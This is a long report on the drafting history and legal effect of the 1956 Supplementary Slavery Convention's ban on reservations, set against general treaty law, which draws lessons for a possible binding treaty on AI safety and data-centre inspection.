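# Bans on treaty reservations, from the 1956 Slavery Convention to AI safety treaties

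## What a treaty reservation is and what the 1956 Convention required

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change some of the treaty's duties for itself. Governments use reservations when they can accept most of an agreement but not all of it. Many treaties allow them, some allow only particular ones, and some forbid them altogether. One treaty that forbids them is the United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery*, whose full title also names the slave trade and practices that resemble slavery. A conference in Geneva concluded it on 7 September 1956. Its Article 9 reads in full: "No reservations may be made to this Convention."

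That sentence barred states from joining on their own terms, yet the parties later differed widely in what they did about slavery and bonded labour. This makes the Convention a good test case for anyone considering the same sentence to protect a treaty on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

In this report, an AI safety treaty is a written agreement between states, binding in international law, that obliges them to limit or supervise the building and use of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term excludes voluntary pledges by companies and joint statements that governments never meant to be binding. Frontier developers are the companies and public bodies that train such models. They cannot make reservations, because only a state can be a party to the treaty and only a party can make one. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office,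 1980), the official British print of the 1969 agreement in which states codified the law of treaties, defines a reservation as a statement "made by a State". A developer can press its government to make a reservation, but the treaty reaches the developer only through what that government does at home, by statute, licence or inspection. A government cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a failure to carry out the treaty.

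### Joining a treaty, with or without an exception

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, by signing it and then ratifying it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a signature alone does not normally oblige a state to carry out the treaty, only to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, meaning the aims of the treaty as a whole. The state ratifies by depositing a formal document that accepts the treaty as binding. Between the two steps, the government can win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Even after a vote in parliament, the document must reach the depositary, the office that receives and circulates ratifications and statements. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the 1956 Convention and several hundred other treaties. A state that has not signed can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification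 but takes one step.

The Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", which a state makes when signing, ratifying or acceding to a treaty, and which "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of certain provisions for that state. A state that makes a reservation when signing must confirm it in writing when it ratifies. It can withdraw a reservation at any time, but it ordinarily cannot add one after joining the treaty.

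Article 5 of a hypothetical treaty requires every party to let international inspectors into any data centre that trains a model above a certain size. Arcadia, a hypothetical country, ratifies the treaty but states in an attached note that it "understands" Article 5 not to apply to data centres that its armed forces run. Article 5 contains no such exception, so the note reduces Arcadia's duty and is a reservation, even though Arcadia calls it an understanding.

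An interpretive declaration can look much like a reservation, but it states how a state reads a provision without claiming to change the state's duty. If Arcadia had written that it takes "data centre" to include a cluster of machines spread over several buildings, it would have been interpreting an unclear phrase, and the other parties could have adopted or disputed its reading. *Reservations to Treaties*, a guide completed in 2011 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, distinguishes the two kinds of statement by the legal effect the state seeks. Where a treaty forbids reservations, the guide presumes that a statement is not a reservation unless it in fact purports to exclude or modify a duty. Under such a ban, a state that wants to exclude a duty has a strong incentive to call the exclusion an interpretation. The guide closes one way of doing this by applying the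 rules on reservations when a state makes its consent to the treaty conditional on a particular reading.

An objection is a state's formal statement opposing another state's reservation. The effect of an objection has changed a great deal over the past century, which explains why a drafter might want a clause like Article 9.

### The legal default

Under the older rule, a state that made a reservation could not become a party to the treaty until every other party had accepted the reservation, expressly or by silence. The idea came from contract, where one party cannot change the terms alone, so a reservation amounts to a new offer.

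*Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951) traces how the rule worked. In 1925 Austria signed a convention on opium and drugs with a reservation to part of its control system. A committee of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, concluded in 1927 that unless all the contracting parties accepted such a reservation, both the reservation and the signature were void. The League's Council adopted the report, its Secretary-General applied it, and the UN's Secretary-General continued the practice. Getting replies from all the parties could be slow. Hungary acceded to the 1926 Slavery Convention, the treaty that the 1956 one supplements, in April 1927, and the United States in March 1929, both with reservations. In August 1930 fourteen states had still not replied about Hungary's reservations, and ten had not replied about the American ones.

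The rule came under strain with the Genocide Convention of 1948, which has no clause on reservations. By the end of 1950, eight states had proposed eighteen reservations to it. All eight proposed reservations to Article IX, which lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Some other states objected, and in November 1950 the General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties rejected.

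The International Court of Justice answered this question in *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), by seven votes to five. The majority agreed that no reservation can take effect against a state without that state's consent, but denied that the law required every party to accept a reservation before the reserving state could join. Unanimity was only an administrative practice, and states in the Americas followed a different one, under which a reserving state became a party whatever the objections. The majority inferred that the states behind the Genocide Convention, which shared a humanitarian aim and had no private advantage to protect, wanted as many parties as possible. In its view, excluding a state over a minor reservation would weaken the Convention's authority, but admitting a state whose reservation defeated the Convention's purpose would be worse.

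The majority therefore held that a state may become a party with a reservation if the reservation is compatible with the object and purpose of the treaty. Other states should use the same test when they decide whether to object. Each state applies the test "individually and from its own standpoint", so one party may treat the reserving state as a fellow party while another refuses to. The majority conceded that the drawbacks of such disagreement "are real", and added that an article on reservations could have avoided them. They confined their answer to the Genocide Convention.

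Four of the five judges in the minority, including Guerrero, wrote the joint dissent. They thought the object-and-purpose test unworkable. The purpose of the Genocide Convention was obviously to repress genocide, but they asked whether that included the articles on enforcement, which were the ones on which states were making reservations. Under the test, each state must sort a treaty's provisions into major and minor ones, and nothing ensures that any two states will sort them alike. The number of parties also becomes uncertain. The Genocide Convention needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, so if one of the twenty carried a disputed reservation, some states would regard the treaty as in force and others would not. The four judges would rather lose a state altogether than admit it on altered terms against the wishes of states that had accepted the whole treaty.

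They also pointed out that states drafting a treaty could remedy this simply by writing whatever rule on reservations they wanted, as many already had. The European human rights convention of 1950, for instance, permits a reservation only where an existing national law conflicts with a particular provision, and rules out reservations "of a general character".

On the record of practice up to 1951 the dissenters arguably had the better case. The majority had the better sense of where practice was going. When states wrote the Vienna Convention eighteen years later, they adopted the majority's test, but only as a fallback. Under Article 19 a state may make a reservation unless:

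- the treaty prohibits it;
- the treaty permits only specified reservations, and this is not one of them; or
- in any other case, the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The order matters. Where a treaty prohibits all reservations, nobody needs to reach the third question.

Under Article 20, a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises needs no acceptance from the other states. For other reservations, acceptance by one other state is normally enough to make the reserving state a party, whereas the old practice required all of them to accept. A state that has not objected after twelve months is treated as having accepted.

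Suppose the inspection treaty has no clause on reservations and Arcadia's military exception passes the object-and-purpose test. Belmark does nothing for a year and so accepts the exception. Under Article 21, the exception then applies in both directions between the two states, so Belmark does not owe Arcadia inspection of its own military data centres. Corvia objects but does not rule out treaty relations with Arcadia. The treaty is still in force between them, but the inspection duty does not apply to the extent of the reservation. Because the reservation is an outright exclusion, the effect is about the same as for Belmark. Dorn objects and declares that it will have no treaty relations with Arcadia. Article 5 still applies in full among Belmark, Corvia and Dorn.

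An ordinary objection therefore has very little effect on the reserving state. Reciprocity might deter a state from making a reservation, since other parties gain the same exemption against it. But some duties lack even this deterrent. If a state reserved a right to tolerate debt bondage, no other state would gain anything by tolerating it in return. The International Law Commission accordingly treats the other parties' duties as unchanged where the nature of the obligation leaves no room for reciprocity.

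Two exceptions in Article 20 could matter for AI. First, a reservation still needs every party's acceptance if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented on the essential condition that all of them apply it in full. A treaty among a handful of states with frontier developers might qualify. Second, a reservation to a treaty that founds an international organisation needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

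The dissenters' question about enforcement has persisted. Under the Commission's guide, a reservation is incompatible with a treaty if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's *raison d'être*. A reservation against inspection or dispute settlement is therefore not automatically incompatible. Much depends on whether the clause is essential to the treaty's purpose, which lawyers must decide for each treaty.

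None of this was available in 1956. The Vienna Convention entered into force only in January 1980 and does not govern earlier treaties, except where its rules bind states independently of it. The drafters in Geneva had the Court's opinion, which the Court had limited to one convention, and a forceful dissent. Under both, a clause in a treaty could settle in advance whether reservations were allowed.

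### The duties in the 1956 Convention

Article 1 deals with four practices. In debt bondage, a debtor pledges his own labour, or that of someone under his control, as security for a debt, and either the fair value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt or the length and nature of the work are not defined. In serfdom, law, custom or agreement ties a tenant to another person's land and to some service for that person, and the tenant is not free to change his status. The third practice is what Allain's *Slavery Convention*, a historical note for the UN, calls servile marriage. It covers giving a woman in marriage for payment when she has no right to refuse, transferring a wife to another man for value "or otherwise", and passing on a widow by inheritance. The fourth is child exploitation, where parents or a guardian hand over someone under eighteen so that another person can exploit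 the child or the child's labour.

The Convention defines these practices more precisely than it states what a party must do about them. A party must take "all practicable and necessary legislative and other measures" to bring about their complete abolition "progressively and as soon as possible". This is a progressive duty, meaning a duty to reach a result over time. It has no deadline or milestones, so a government can argue that it needs more time, and it can also argue that further measures are not "practicable". A party that did nothing at all would plainly be in breach, but it is much harder to say when a party that did something has done too little.

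The phrase came from the 1926 Slavery Convention, which had applied it to slavery itself. According to Allain, some delegations wanted the same gradual duty for the four practices. Others pointed to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that "no one shall be held in slavery or servitude". That pledge is hard to reconcile with ending servitude gradually. In February 1956 the draft was still titled "Draft Supplementary Convention on Slavery and Servitude". By September the negotiators had replaced "servitude" with "institutions and practices similar to slavery" but kept the gradual timetable.

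The Convention's criminal-law duties contain no language of gradual progress, and a government can quickly check its penal code against them. Under Article 3, carrying slaves from one country to another, or attempting or assisting it, "shall be a criminal offence" with "very severe penalties". Parties must also take all effective measures to prevent their ships, aircraft, ports, airfields and coasts from being used to transport slaves. Article 6 requires parties to punish enslaving another person or inducing someone into slavery, along with attempts, complicity and conspiracy.

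Article 6, however, contains both immediate and gradual duties. Its second paragraph extends the offence to inducing a person into debt bondage, serfdom or the other servile conditions, but makes that extension subject to the opening paragraph of Article 1, which allows gradual compliance. Article 6 also makes *enslaving* someone a crime, but the general duty to abolish slavery remained in the 1926 Convention, which the 1956 preamble describes as still operative, and states could still fulfil that duty progressively.

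The remaining substantive articles vary just as much. Article 4 automatically frees any slave who takes refuge aboard a party's vessel. Article 5 requires parties to punish the branding or mutilation of slaves and people of servile status in countries where abolition "is not yet complete", which implies that some countries would join before completing abolition. Under Article 2, parties agree to set minimum ages of marriage "where appropriate" and to "encourage" the registration of marriages.

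The Convention provides little supervision. Under Article 8, parties promise in general terms to co-operate, and they must send the UN Secretary-General copies of the laws, regulations and administrative measures they adopt to implement the Convention. The Secretary-General passes these to the other parties and to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which may use them in making recommendations. The Convention creates no committee or inspectors and does not require parties to report how many people remain in bondage, so a state could meet the letter of the reporting duty just by sending copies of its statutes.

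Article 10 is tougher because it lets either party to a dispute over the Convention's meaning or application take it to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails, unless they agree on another method. All eight reserving states had tried to escape a similar clause in the Genocide Convention, but Article 9 of the 1956 Convention prevented this by banning reservations. Parties can still formally withdraw, which Article 14 calls denunciation, at the end of each three-year period on six months' notice.

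The Convention needed only two parties to take effect. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery, the Slave Trade* (1957), the official British print, says the Convention entered into force on 30 April 1957, the day the United Kingdom deposited its ratification.

Article 9 covers all of these provisions. It is a full ban, meaning that it forbids reservations to any part of the treaty, and it protects the request to encourage marriage registration exactly as it protects the duty to punish slave traders. Calling Articles 3 and 6 the core of the Convention adds a classification that is not in the text. The choice is defensible, since those articles name definite crimes and, for enslavement and the slave trade, allow no delay. But the International Law Commission looks in particular to a treaty's title and preamble for its object and purpose, and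 here both give the practices similar to slavery the same prominence as slavery and the slave trade. Those practices were also the main thing that a *supplementary* convention had to add. On that reading, the duty in Article 1 to end them is the most central in the Convention, even though it allows states the most time to comply.

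## How the drafters of 1956 came to forbid every reservation

The 1926 Slavery Convention had no general rule on reservations, but its own Article 9 dealt with territories. In the official British print, the article lets a party declare on joining that its acceptance does not bind "some or all of the territories" that it rules or protects. The party can exclude them from the whole Convention or from particular provisions, and bring them in later. Colonial powers were the likely users, but the wording also covers a party's home territory. Article 2 uses the same terms for the territories where a party must suppress the slave trade and abolish slavery, and those have to include its home territory. On a literal reading, a state could join the 1926 Convention and exclude any of its provisions in any of its territories.

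Four states also attached statements, which the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces. The United States, acceding in March 1929, accepted everything except a clause in Article 5 that let governments continue using forced labour "for public purposes". The United States opposed all forced labour except as punishment for a convicted criminal, so its reservation left it with a stricter rule than the treaty's.

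The other three statements were about ships. Article 3 committed the parties to negotiate a further convention on the slave trade at sea, modelled on a 1925 convention on the arms trade that had a separate category of "native vessels". India declared that Article 3 could not oblige it to join any convention that classed ships as native vessels, or gave them fewer rights than similar foreign ships, because Indians owned or commanded them or made up half the crew. Burma repeated this when it became a party in its own right in 1937. Iran said it was "interpreting" Article 3 as unable to make it accept the category for its ships. That was closer to an interpretive declaration than to a reservation, since Article 3 already promised that the future convention would treat all parties' ships alike. Iran signed the Convention but did not ratify it, so its statement had no effect.

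None of the four tried to avoid the duty to abolish slavery. Hungary's own reservations had stalled under the old unanimity rule. The Dutch database lists Hungary as a party only from February 1933, with no reservation, so it may have given them up.

### The ten-state committee

The new treaty began as a British draft. The UN's Economic and Social Council gave it to a committee of ten states: Australia, Ecuador, Egypt, France, India, the Netherlands, Turkey, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. They met in New York from 16 January to 6 February 1956. The committee's report, *Draft Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery, the Slave Trade* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1956), records each proposal and the number of votes for and against it, but not which states cast them. The committee often split five to five, and tied proposals failed.

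Article 7 of the British draft let a state make a reservation to a particular provision to the extent that a law "then in force" in its territory conflicted with that provision. The state had to describe the law briefly, and it could not make reservations "of a general character". The European human rights convention of 1950 used the same formula.

The British clause covered only existing laws, and a government had to name the law it wanted to keep. But the clause suited a slavery treaty badly, because the treaty was meant to change the laws that conflicted with it. A state whose statutes recognised debt bondage could have cited them and kept them. Hansard (1956), the official record of the British Parliament, reports that the MP Barnett Janner told the Commons in December 1956 that King Saud of Saudi Arabia had recently signed a law empowering a minister to license slave dealers. Even a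 government with a law like that could have joined the treaty and used the clause to keep it.

The committee reached Article 7 on 31 January. The Soviet delegate, who had already listed it among the draft's defects, wanted to delete it without replacing it. The chairman, Trevett Cutts of Australia, reminded members that the General Assembly had recommended that drafters of new treaties consider saying whether states could make reservations and what effect these would have. The Assembly had made this recommendation after the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on the Genocide Convention.

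A representative of the UN Secretariat's Legal Office then warned the committee that if the treaty had no article on reservations and states ratified it with reservations, the Secretary-General would need to be told what to do. The Soviet delegate replied that the Assembly had settled this too, by telling the Secretary-General to go on receiving reservations and objections "without passing upon the legal effect of such documents".

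That was a fair answer about the depositary's job, but it left open whether a state with a disputed reservation was a party at all. The question had some urgency because the committee had agreed the day before that two parties would be enough to bring the treaty into force, so a single disputed reservation could have put its entry into force in doubt.

The committee voted as follows.

| Date (1956) | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
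|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | France: drop the sentence barring general reservations | 3 | 0 | 6 | Adopted |
| 31 January | France: let states reserve customs as well as laws | 2 | 3 | 5 | Rejected |
| 31 January | The British clause, with the first French change | 2 | 4 | 4 | Rejected |
| 2 February | France: no reservations at all | 6 | 3 | 1 | Adopted |
| 2 February | Yugoslavia: reservations to all but listed articles | – | – | – | Never put to the vote |

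Both French amendments of 31 January would have made reservations easier. When the amended clause failed, France instead proposed at the same meeting that states "may not make any reservations whatsoever". By 2 February it had shortened this to the sentence that is now Article 9. The report does not explain why France changed its position.

Yugoslavia proposed a protected core, a design that forbids reservations to listed articles and permits them elsewhere. Its text allowed reservations to articles "other than Articles", followed by a blank where the list would go. To adopt it, the committee would have had to decide which articles were central. Four days of the session remained, and members had repeatedly tied in votes on what those articles should say.

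The best explanation for the full ban may be that the French sentence was the only complete rule on offer. By 2 February, the committee had rejected the British text, and the Yugoslav one was unfinished. The French sentence also answered the Legal Office's question and required no agreement about which parts of the treaty mattered most. This explanation is an inference. The report records that some members thought an article on reservations unnecessary, some wanted to forbid reservations entirely, and some wanted to permit them to certain articles, but it gives no arguments for any of these views. Members may also have believed that a treaty against slavery should admit no exceptions, although the report doesn't record anyone saying so.

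### The clause at the Geneva conference

The draft went back to the UN Economic and Social Council in April. The Council's *916th Meeting* (1956) records a long general debate in which delegates attacked the provisions on searching ships and on colonial territories but did not mention the ban on reservations.

The United States and Canada had particular reason to object to the ban. Walter Kotschnig of the United States recalled his country's reservation of 1929 and called its position on slavery absolutist. He then gave two reasons, unrelated to the ban, why the United States would not sign the new treaty: it would serve no purpose on American territory, and he did not expect states outside the 1926 Convention to join it. Canada, one of only two governments that had sent comments on the British reservations clause, said it would find it difficult to adhere to the draft as it stood, but did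 not say whether the ban was part of the difficulty.

Egypt wanted the General Assembly to examine the draft before any conference met. The UN Economic and Social Council voted down Egypt's amendments, and its *917th Meeting* (1956) records a vote of 12 to 1, with 5 abstentions, to call a conference.

Fifty-one states sent representatives to the conference, which met in Geneva from 13 August to 4 September 1956. Eight more sent observers, including Saudi Arabia. According to the conference's Final Act (United Nations, 1956), delegates worked from the committee's draft and adopted the finished treaty by 40 votes to none, with 3 abstentions.

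The conference left the wording of the ban unchanged. The ban moved from Article 7 to Article 9 because the conference inserted two articles ahead of it, one on slaves who take refuge aboard ships and one containing definitions. Delegates did change the withdrawal terms. The committee's draft let a party withdraw at any time on a year's notice, and the conference replaced this with fixed three-year periods, a scheme France had proposed in New York without success. Since delegates were willing to rewrite those terms, they probably kept the ban on purpose. The Final Act mentions no debate or separate vote on the ban, so it doesn't show how hard anyone argued for or against it.

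### How "progressively" survived

The committee settled the pace of abolition about a week before it turned to reservations. Article 1 of the British draft required parties to end debt bondage and the other practices "progressively and as soon as possible". The Soviet delegate moved to delete "progressively and", which he thought weakened the article and contradicted the UN Charter. Egypt had wanted to remove the whole phrase but withdrew its amendment in favour of the Soviet one.

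The British delegate answered that these practices were centuries-old traditions in some parts of the world, and that abolishing them at once would cause considerable disorganisation. The Dutch delegate added that the League of Nations' good reasons for allowing gradual abolition of slavery in 1926 applied even more strongly to the lesser practices. Another Dutch delegate, Schurmann, later told the Council that the treaty was meant to help countries already attempting reform, not to attack them.

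The Soviet amendment failed on a tie, with five votes on each side. At the next meeting the Soviet delegate asked for a separate vote on whether to keep the phrase, which meant that a tie would now remove it. The committee had just lost the words "including legislation" from the same paragraph in this way, and had to restore a reference to legislation afterwards. This time five members voted to keep the phrase, four voted against and one abstained. If the abstaining member had voted no, the tie would have removed the gradual timetable from the draft.

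The committee was stricter about another possible excuse for delay. Ecuador, Egypt and India proposed a paragraph for the preamble saying that progress against slavery depended on economic, social and cultural advancement as well as on treaties. Some members objected that a government could use this as a pretext for doing nothing until that advancement had happened. The vote was tied, so the proposal failed. The word "progressively" gave governments much the same pretext, and it would carry more weight because it was in an operative article rather than the preamble.

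### How the right to search ships was lost

Britain cared most about the right to search ships. Allain credits a network of nineteenth-century treaties, most of them British in origin, with the effective end of the Atlantic slave trade. Those treaties worked by letting one state's navy search another state's merchant ships. The General Act of Brussels of 1890 confined such searches to a zone around the western Indian Ocean and to vessels under 500 tons.

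The first British draft treated carrying slaves at sea as piracy. In about two weeks the committee narrowed this to a right for any party's warships and military aircraft to stop, search and seize other parties' vessels on reasonable suspicion. The right applied in the Indian Ocean, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, as far south as latitude 26° and as far east as longitude 62°. Egypt and Yugoslavia objected to singling out one region, and complained that Britain had proposed the boundaries orally, leaving them no time to look at a map. The committee approved the boundaries by 6 votes to 4 on 31 January, at the same meeting where it rejected the British clause on reservations.

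In the Council that April, the Egyptian delegate said that members knew well whose warships operated in those waters. He argued that any slave trade remaining there was a small illegal traffic, comparable to drug smuggling, and did not justify military searches. Indonesia, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Greece also criticised the article.

The fight continued at Geneva, and the UN Secretariat summarised it a year later in *The Relation Between the Articles Concerning the Law of the Sea* (1958). Opponents said that searches would infringe national sovereignty and the freedom of navigation, and that navies could abuse the right to search. They also objected that the zone was larger than the one of 1890 and had no tonnage limit. They argued that naming a zone implied that the countries around it tolerated slave trading, for which nobody had reliable and up-to-date evidence.

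Supporters replied that small boats could slip past even a vigilant coastal state, and that the crew of a foreign warship might be the only witnesses. If the crew could not check their suspicion on the spot, probably nobody would. Supporters also argued that granting the right by treaty was itself an exercise of sovereignty. They added that navies had long been free to search suspected pirates and had not abused the power, and that confining the right to a limited zone would keep interference with shipping to a minimum.

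The supporters had the stronger practical argument, since requiring each state to watch its own ships does nothing about a state that fails to do so, but they lacked the votes. Belgium, France, Turkey and the United Kingdom offered a compromise that dropped the zone and the power of seizure, limited searches to vessels under 500 tons, and left any further action to the state whose flag the vessel flew. They withdrew it for lack of support. The conference then adopted a text from Egypt, India and the Soviet Union, with amendments from Portugal and one other state, under which each party polices its own ships, aircraft, ports and coasts.

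The same article became tougher in one respect. The committee's draft covered carrying slaves only on the high seas. In New York, India had tried to make it a crime to carry them anywhere, including across land borders, but lost on a tied vote. The Geneva text covers carrying slaves from one country to another "by whatever means of transport".

In Hansard's *Slavery Supplementary Convention*, Janner, a British MP, asks why the British delegate had ended up voting for a clause that prevented searches. In Hansard (1956) for 29 October, another MP, Wade, asks why the government had told its delegate to withdraw his own proposals. Douglas Dodds-Parker, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in December that delegations backed by the Soviet bloc had raised "violent, if unreasonable, objections", and that Britain could not force others to agree. He added that Britain still had whatever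 search rights the Brussels Act gave it. Those rights had shrunk a good deal because, according to the United Nations memorandum, Britain and six other powers had abrogated the Act among themselves in 1919.

### Whether the drafters traded one thing for another

States in New York could not have agreed to the ban on reservations in exchange for freedom from searches, because the right to search ships was still in the draft when the committee adopted the ban on 2 February. The same committee had approved that right two days earlier, and it was dropped only about six months later, at a conference of 51 states. The dates do not rule out a deal in which some states got the ban and others got a gradual timetable.

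Nothing in the accounts of the conference suggests that delegates at Geneva struck a new deal to keep the ban in exchange for dropping the searches. According to the Secretariat's memorandum, the compromise on searches lacked support, and Dodds-Parker's explanation to the Commons agrees with this. The only specific allegation of a trade did not concern reservations. In the same December debate in Hansard, the MP James Johnson said he believed Britain had stopped pressing for searches so that it could keep investigators out of six of its colonies, including the Bahamas. He asked the minister to confirm or deny this, and the minister did neither.

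The committee kept the word "progressively" before it banned reservations, so the ban could have been a concession to opponents of the word, but the states' positions make such a trade unlikely. The Soviet Union was the chief opponent of gradual abolition, so the concession would have had to satisfy it. But it wanted no article on reservations at all, rather than a ban, which would have left it free to reserve against the World Court clause it had just failed to weaken. It lost on both points and got nothing in return. Britain won on "progressively" and lost its reservations clause, but the committee decided the two questions in separate votes a week apart, and its report does not link them.

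The two provisions may still have affected each other, even without a bargain. Britain's draft gave a state with a law on bondage time to change the law under Article 1 and permission to enter a reservation for it under Article 7. Once the committee had kept the first, such a state had much less need of the second. It could join without a reservation, leave the law in place for the time being, and say that it was proceeding progressively.

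The right to search ships, by contrast, would have applied from the day a state joined. Under a full ban on reservations, a government that could not accept this right had to defeat it in the negotiations or stay out of the treaty. The objections listed in the memorandum do not include this problem, so whether it influenced anyone's vote is conjecture, but India's conduct is consistent with it. In 1927, India disliked what the Slavery Convention might lead to for its ships, and it joined with a reservation. In 1956, when the draft already banned reservations, India helped write the text that removed the searches for every state.

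## What the ban did to the treaty's membership and legal terms

The 1956 Convention has 124 parties. None appears to have withdrawn, as the withdrawals column on the Dutch government's page for the treaty is empty. The depositary's record, the United Nations' *Convention supplémentaire relative à l'abolition de l'esclavage, de la traite des esclaves*, lists 35 signatories, all of which later ratified except El Salvador, Liberia and Peru. With one possible exception, every party joined on the same terms.

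The possible exception is Bahrain, which stated when it acceded on 27 March 1990 that its accession "shall in no way constitute recognition of Israel" or lead to relations of any kind between the two states. The United Nations Treaty Series recorded the accession "With the following reservation". Bahrain established diplomatic relations with Israel in 2020 and withdrew the statement on 8 July 2021.

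### Whether Bahrain made a reservation

A reservation must purport to exclude or modify the legal effect of a treaty provision. Bahrain's sentence names no article and doesn't change Bahrain's duties to end debt bondage and punish slave traders. The argument for calling it a reservation depends on the words about relations "of any kind". The Convention creates some relations between its parties, since Article 8 requires them to co-operate and Article 10 would let Israel take Bahrain to the International Court of Justice. If Bahrain meant to rule these out, it was excluding both articles with respect to Israel.

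Under the International Law Commission's 2011 guide, by contrast, a state's statement that joining a treaty does not imply recognition of another party is not a reservation, even if the state also refuses to apply the treaty with that party. The Commission's rapporteur, Alain Pellet, first discussed such statements under the heading of reservations, but reconsidered in his fourth report.

The UN's label is weak evidence, because UN offices labelled the same sentence from Bahrain differently from treaty to treaty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification declaration notes* call it a declaration. When Bahrain withdrew the sentence from several treaties on the same day in 2021, the United Nations (2021) registered the withdrawal of a "declaration" from the 1988 convention on drug trafficking but of a "reservation" from the United Nations' *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment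 of the Crime of Apartheid* (2021).

Israel objected in June 1990. In a note reproduced in the United Nations' *Slavery Convention, signed at Geneva on 25 September 1926*, it called the sentence a political "declaration" incompatible with the purposes of both slavery conventions and promised Bahrain "complete reciprocity". Israel did not cite Article 9, which bans reservations. This is only weak evidence that Israel did not consider the sentence a reservation, because it sent almost the same words about Bahrain's accession to the Genocide Convention, which has no such article.

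Bahrain joined the 1956 Convention and the Genocide Convention on the same day. In joining the Genocide Convention, it declared that no dispute could go to the International Court of Justice without the consent of every party to the dispute. *Reservations and Declarations* shows that Bahrain filed both this statement and the one about Israel under the convention on racial discrimination. It attached only the statement about Israel to the 1956 Convention, which has much the same clause on the Court. Its officials apparently thought Article 9 ruled out the statement about the Court but not the one about Israel. They were probably right, and if so, no party has clearly broken the ban in almost seventy years.

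The remaining statements on file are not reservations either, because the states that made them were not trying to change their own duties. In 1983 Argentina rejected Britain's extension of the Convention to the Falkland Islands, and in 2018 Israel and the United States denied that Palestine was a state that could join. All three were already parties when they made these statements.

### What happens if a state files a forbidden reservation

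Since nobody has clearly tested Article 9, evidence of how a ban works in practice has to come from other treaties. For treaties that forbid reservations, the UN's *Treaty Handbook* sets out a stricter practice than the one the Soviet delegate described in 1956. The Secretary-General, as depositary, sees the document first. If a statement plainly purports to change the state's duties, he refuses both the statement and the ratification it came with, and takes the matter up with the government. If the statement is ambiguous, he may ask what it means. Once the government confirms that it is not making a reservation, he accepts the ratification and circulates the statement. The public record could therefore omit attempted reservations that officials stopped in private.

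The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, refused Bahrain's reservations to another treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although the problem there was lateness. Bahrain tried to add them in 2006, after it had joined. The Secretary-General circulated them and gave the other parties twelve months to object. The Netherlands and others did, and he did not accept the reservations for deposit.

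If the depositary does not block a forbidden reservation, the other parties can object to it. Under the Commission's guide, a forbidden reservation is void from the start whether or not anyone objects, so twelve months' silence does not count as acceptance. The guide still recommends that states object promptly and give their reasons.

A state that makes a banned reservation may not be a party to the treaty. Suppose Arcadia ratifies an inspection treaty that bans all reservations, but attaches one refusing to admit inspectors to its military data centres. One view is that Arcadia never agreed to a treaty that included those inspections, so its ratification is void along with its reservation. The other view is that Arcadia chose to join, so its reservation has no effect and it must admit the inspectors.

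The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* shows that governments have taken both positions on the Genocide Convention. In 1966 the Netherlands refused to regard as a party any state that had made a reservation to Article IX, the clause on the Court. Croatia, by contrast, insisted in 2001 that the whole Convention applied between it and Yugoslavia, including Article IX, which Yugoslavia had tried to exclude. Britain has repeatedly refused to accept reservations to Article IX, but it has not said in its objections whether the reserving state is a party.

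The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sided with the second view in its General Comment 24 of 1994. It said that an unacceptable reservation will generally be severable, so that the Covenant applies to the state without the reservation. Britain, France and the United States disagreed. Their underlying objection was that a treaty binds a state only because the state agreed to it, so nobody else can hold the state to a duty it expressly refused. The American government called its reservations an integral part of its consent to the Covenant. Britain argued that a state whose reservation is fundamentally incompatible with a treaty does not become a party until it withdraws the reservation.

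The Commission's guide takes a middle course by presuming that the state is a full party without its reservation, unless the state has expressed a different intention or other evidence establishes one. The state may declare at any time that it does not intend to be a party without the reservation. If a monitoring body finds the reservation invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months.

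This presumption is sensible, but it could let Arcadia enjoy the standing of a full party for years and announce only when inspectors arrived that it had never accepted the treaty without its exception. The guide is also not binding, and Pellet writes that the Commission never meant to turn it into a convention. Article 9 of the 1956 Convention forbids reservations but does not state what follows if a state makes one.

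### What the ban achieved on the World Court

The best evidence that the ban changed anything comes from Article 10, the clause on the International Court of Justice. In the drafting committee of the UN Economic and Social Council, the Soviet delegate argued that compulsory jurisdiction violated state sovereignty, and proposed requiring "the agreement of all the parties to the dispute". Other members replied that only a compulsory clause could ensure an impartial decision in every case. The amendment lost by 3 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The committee then adopted the article by 8 votes to 1, with Ecuador abstaining because it had not recognised the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

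The Soviet Union was nevertheless the first state to ratify, on 12 April 1957, eighteen days before the United Kingdom. The depositary records no reservation.

It behaved very differently where a treaty let it choose. The International Court of Justice (1989) reported that in February 1989 the Soviet Union withdrew its reservations on the Court's jurisdiction from six treaties:

- the Genocide Convention of 1948;
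- the 1949 convention on trafficking and prostitution;
- the 1952 convention on women's political rights;
- the 1965 convention on racial discrimination;
- the 1979 convention on discrimination against women; and
- the 1984 convention against torture.

Byelorussia and Ukraine, which were separate parties, did the same two months later. The 1956 Convention was not on the list because there was no reservation to withdraw.

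The Soviet delegate had failed to amend the slavery treaty to require the consent of all parties to a dispute. Where treaties allowed reservations, Moscow obtained this rule by reservation instead. *Russian Federation*, a collection of documents on that state's treaty commitments, gives the wording used for the racial discrimination convention: "the consent of all parties to such a dispute is necessary".

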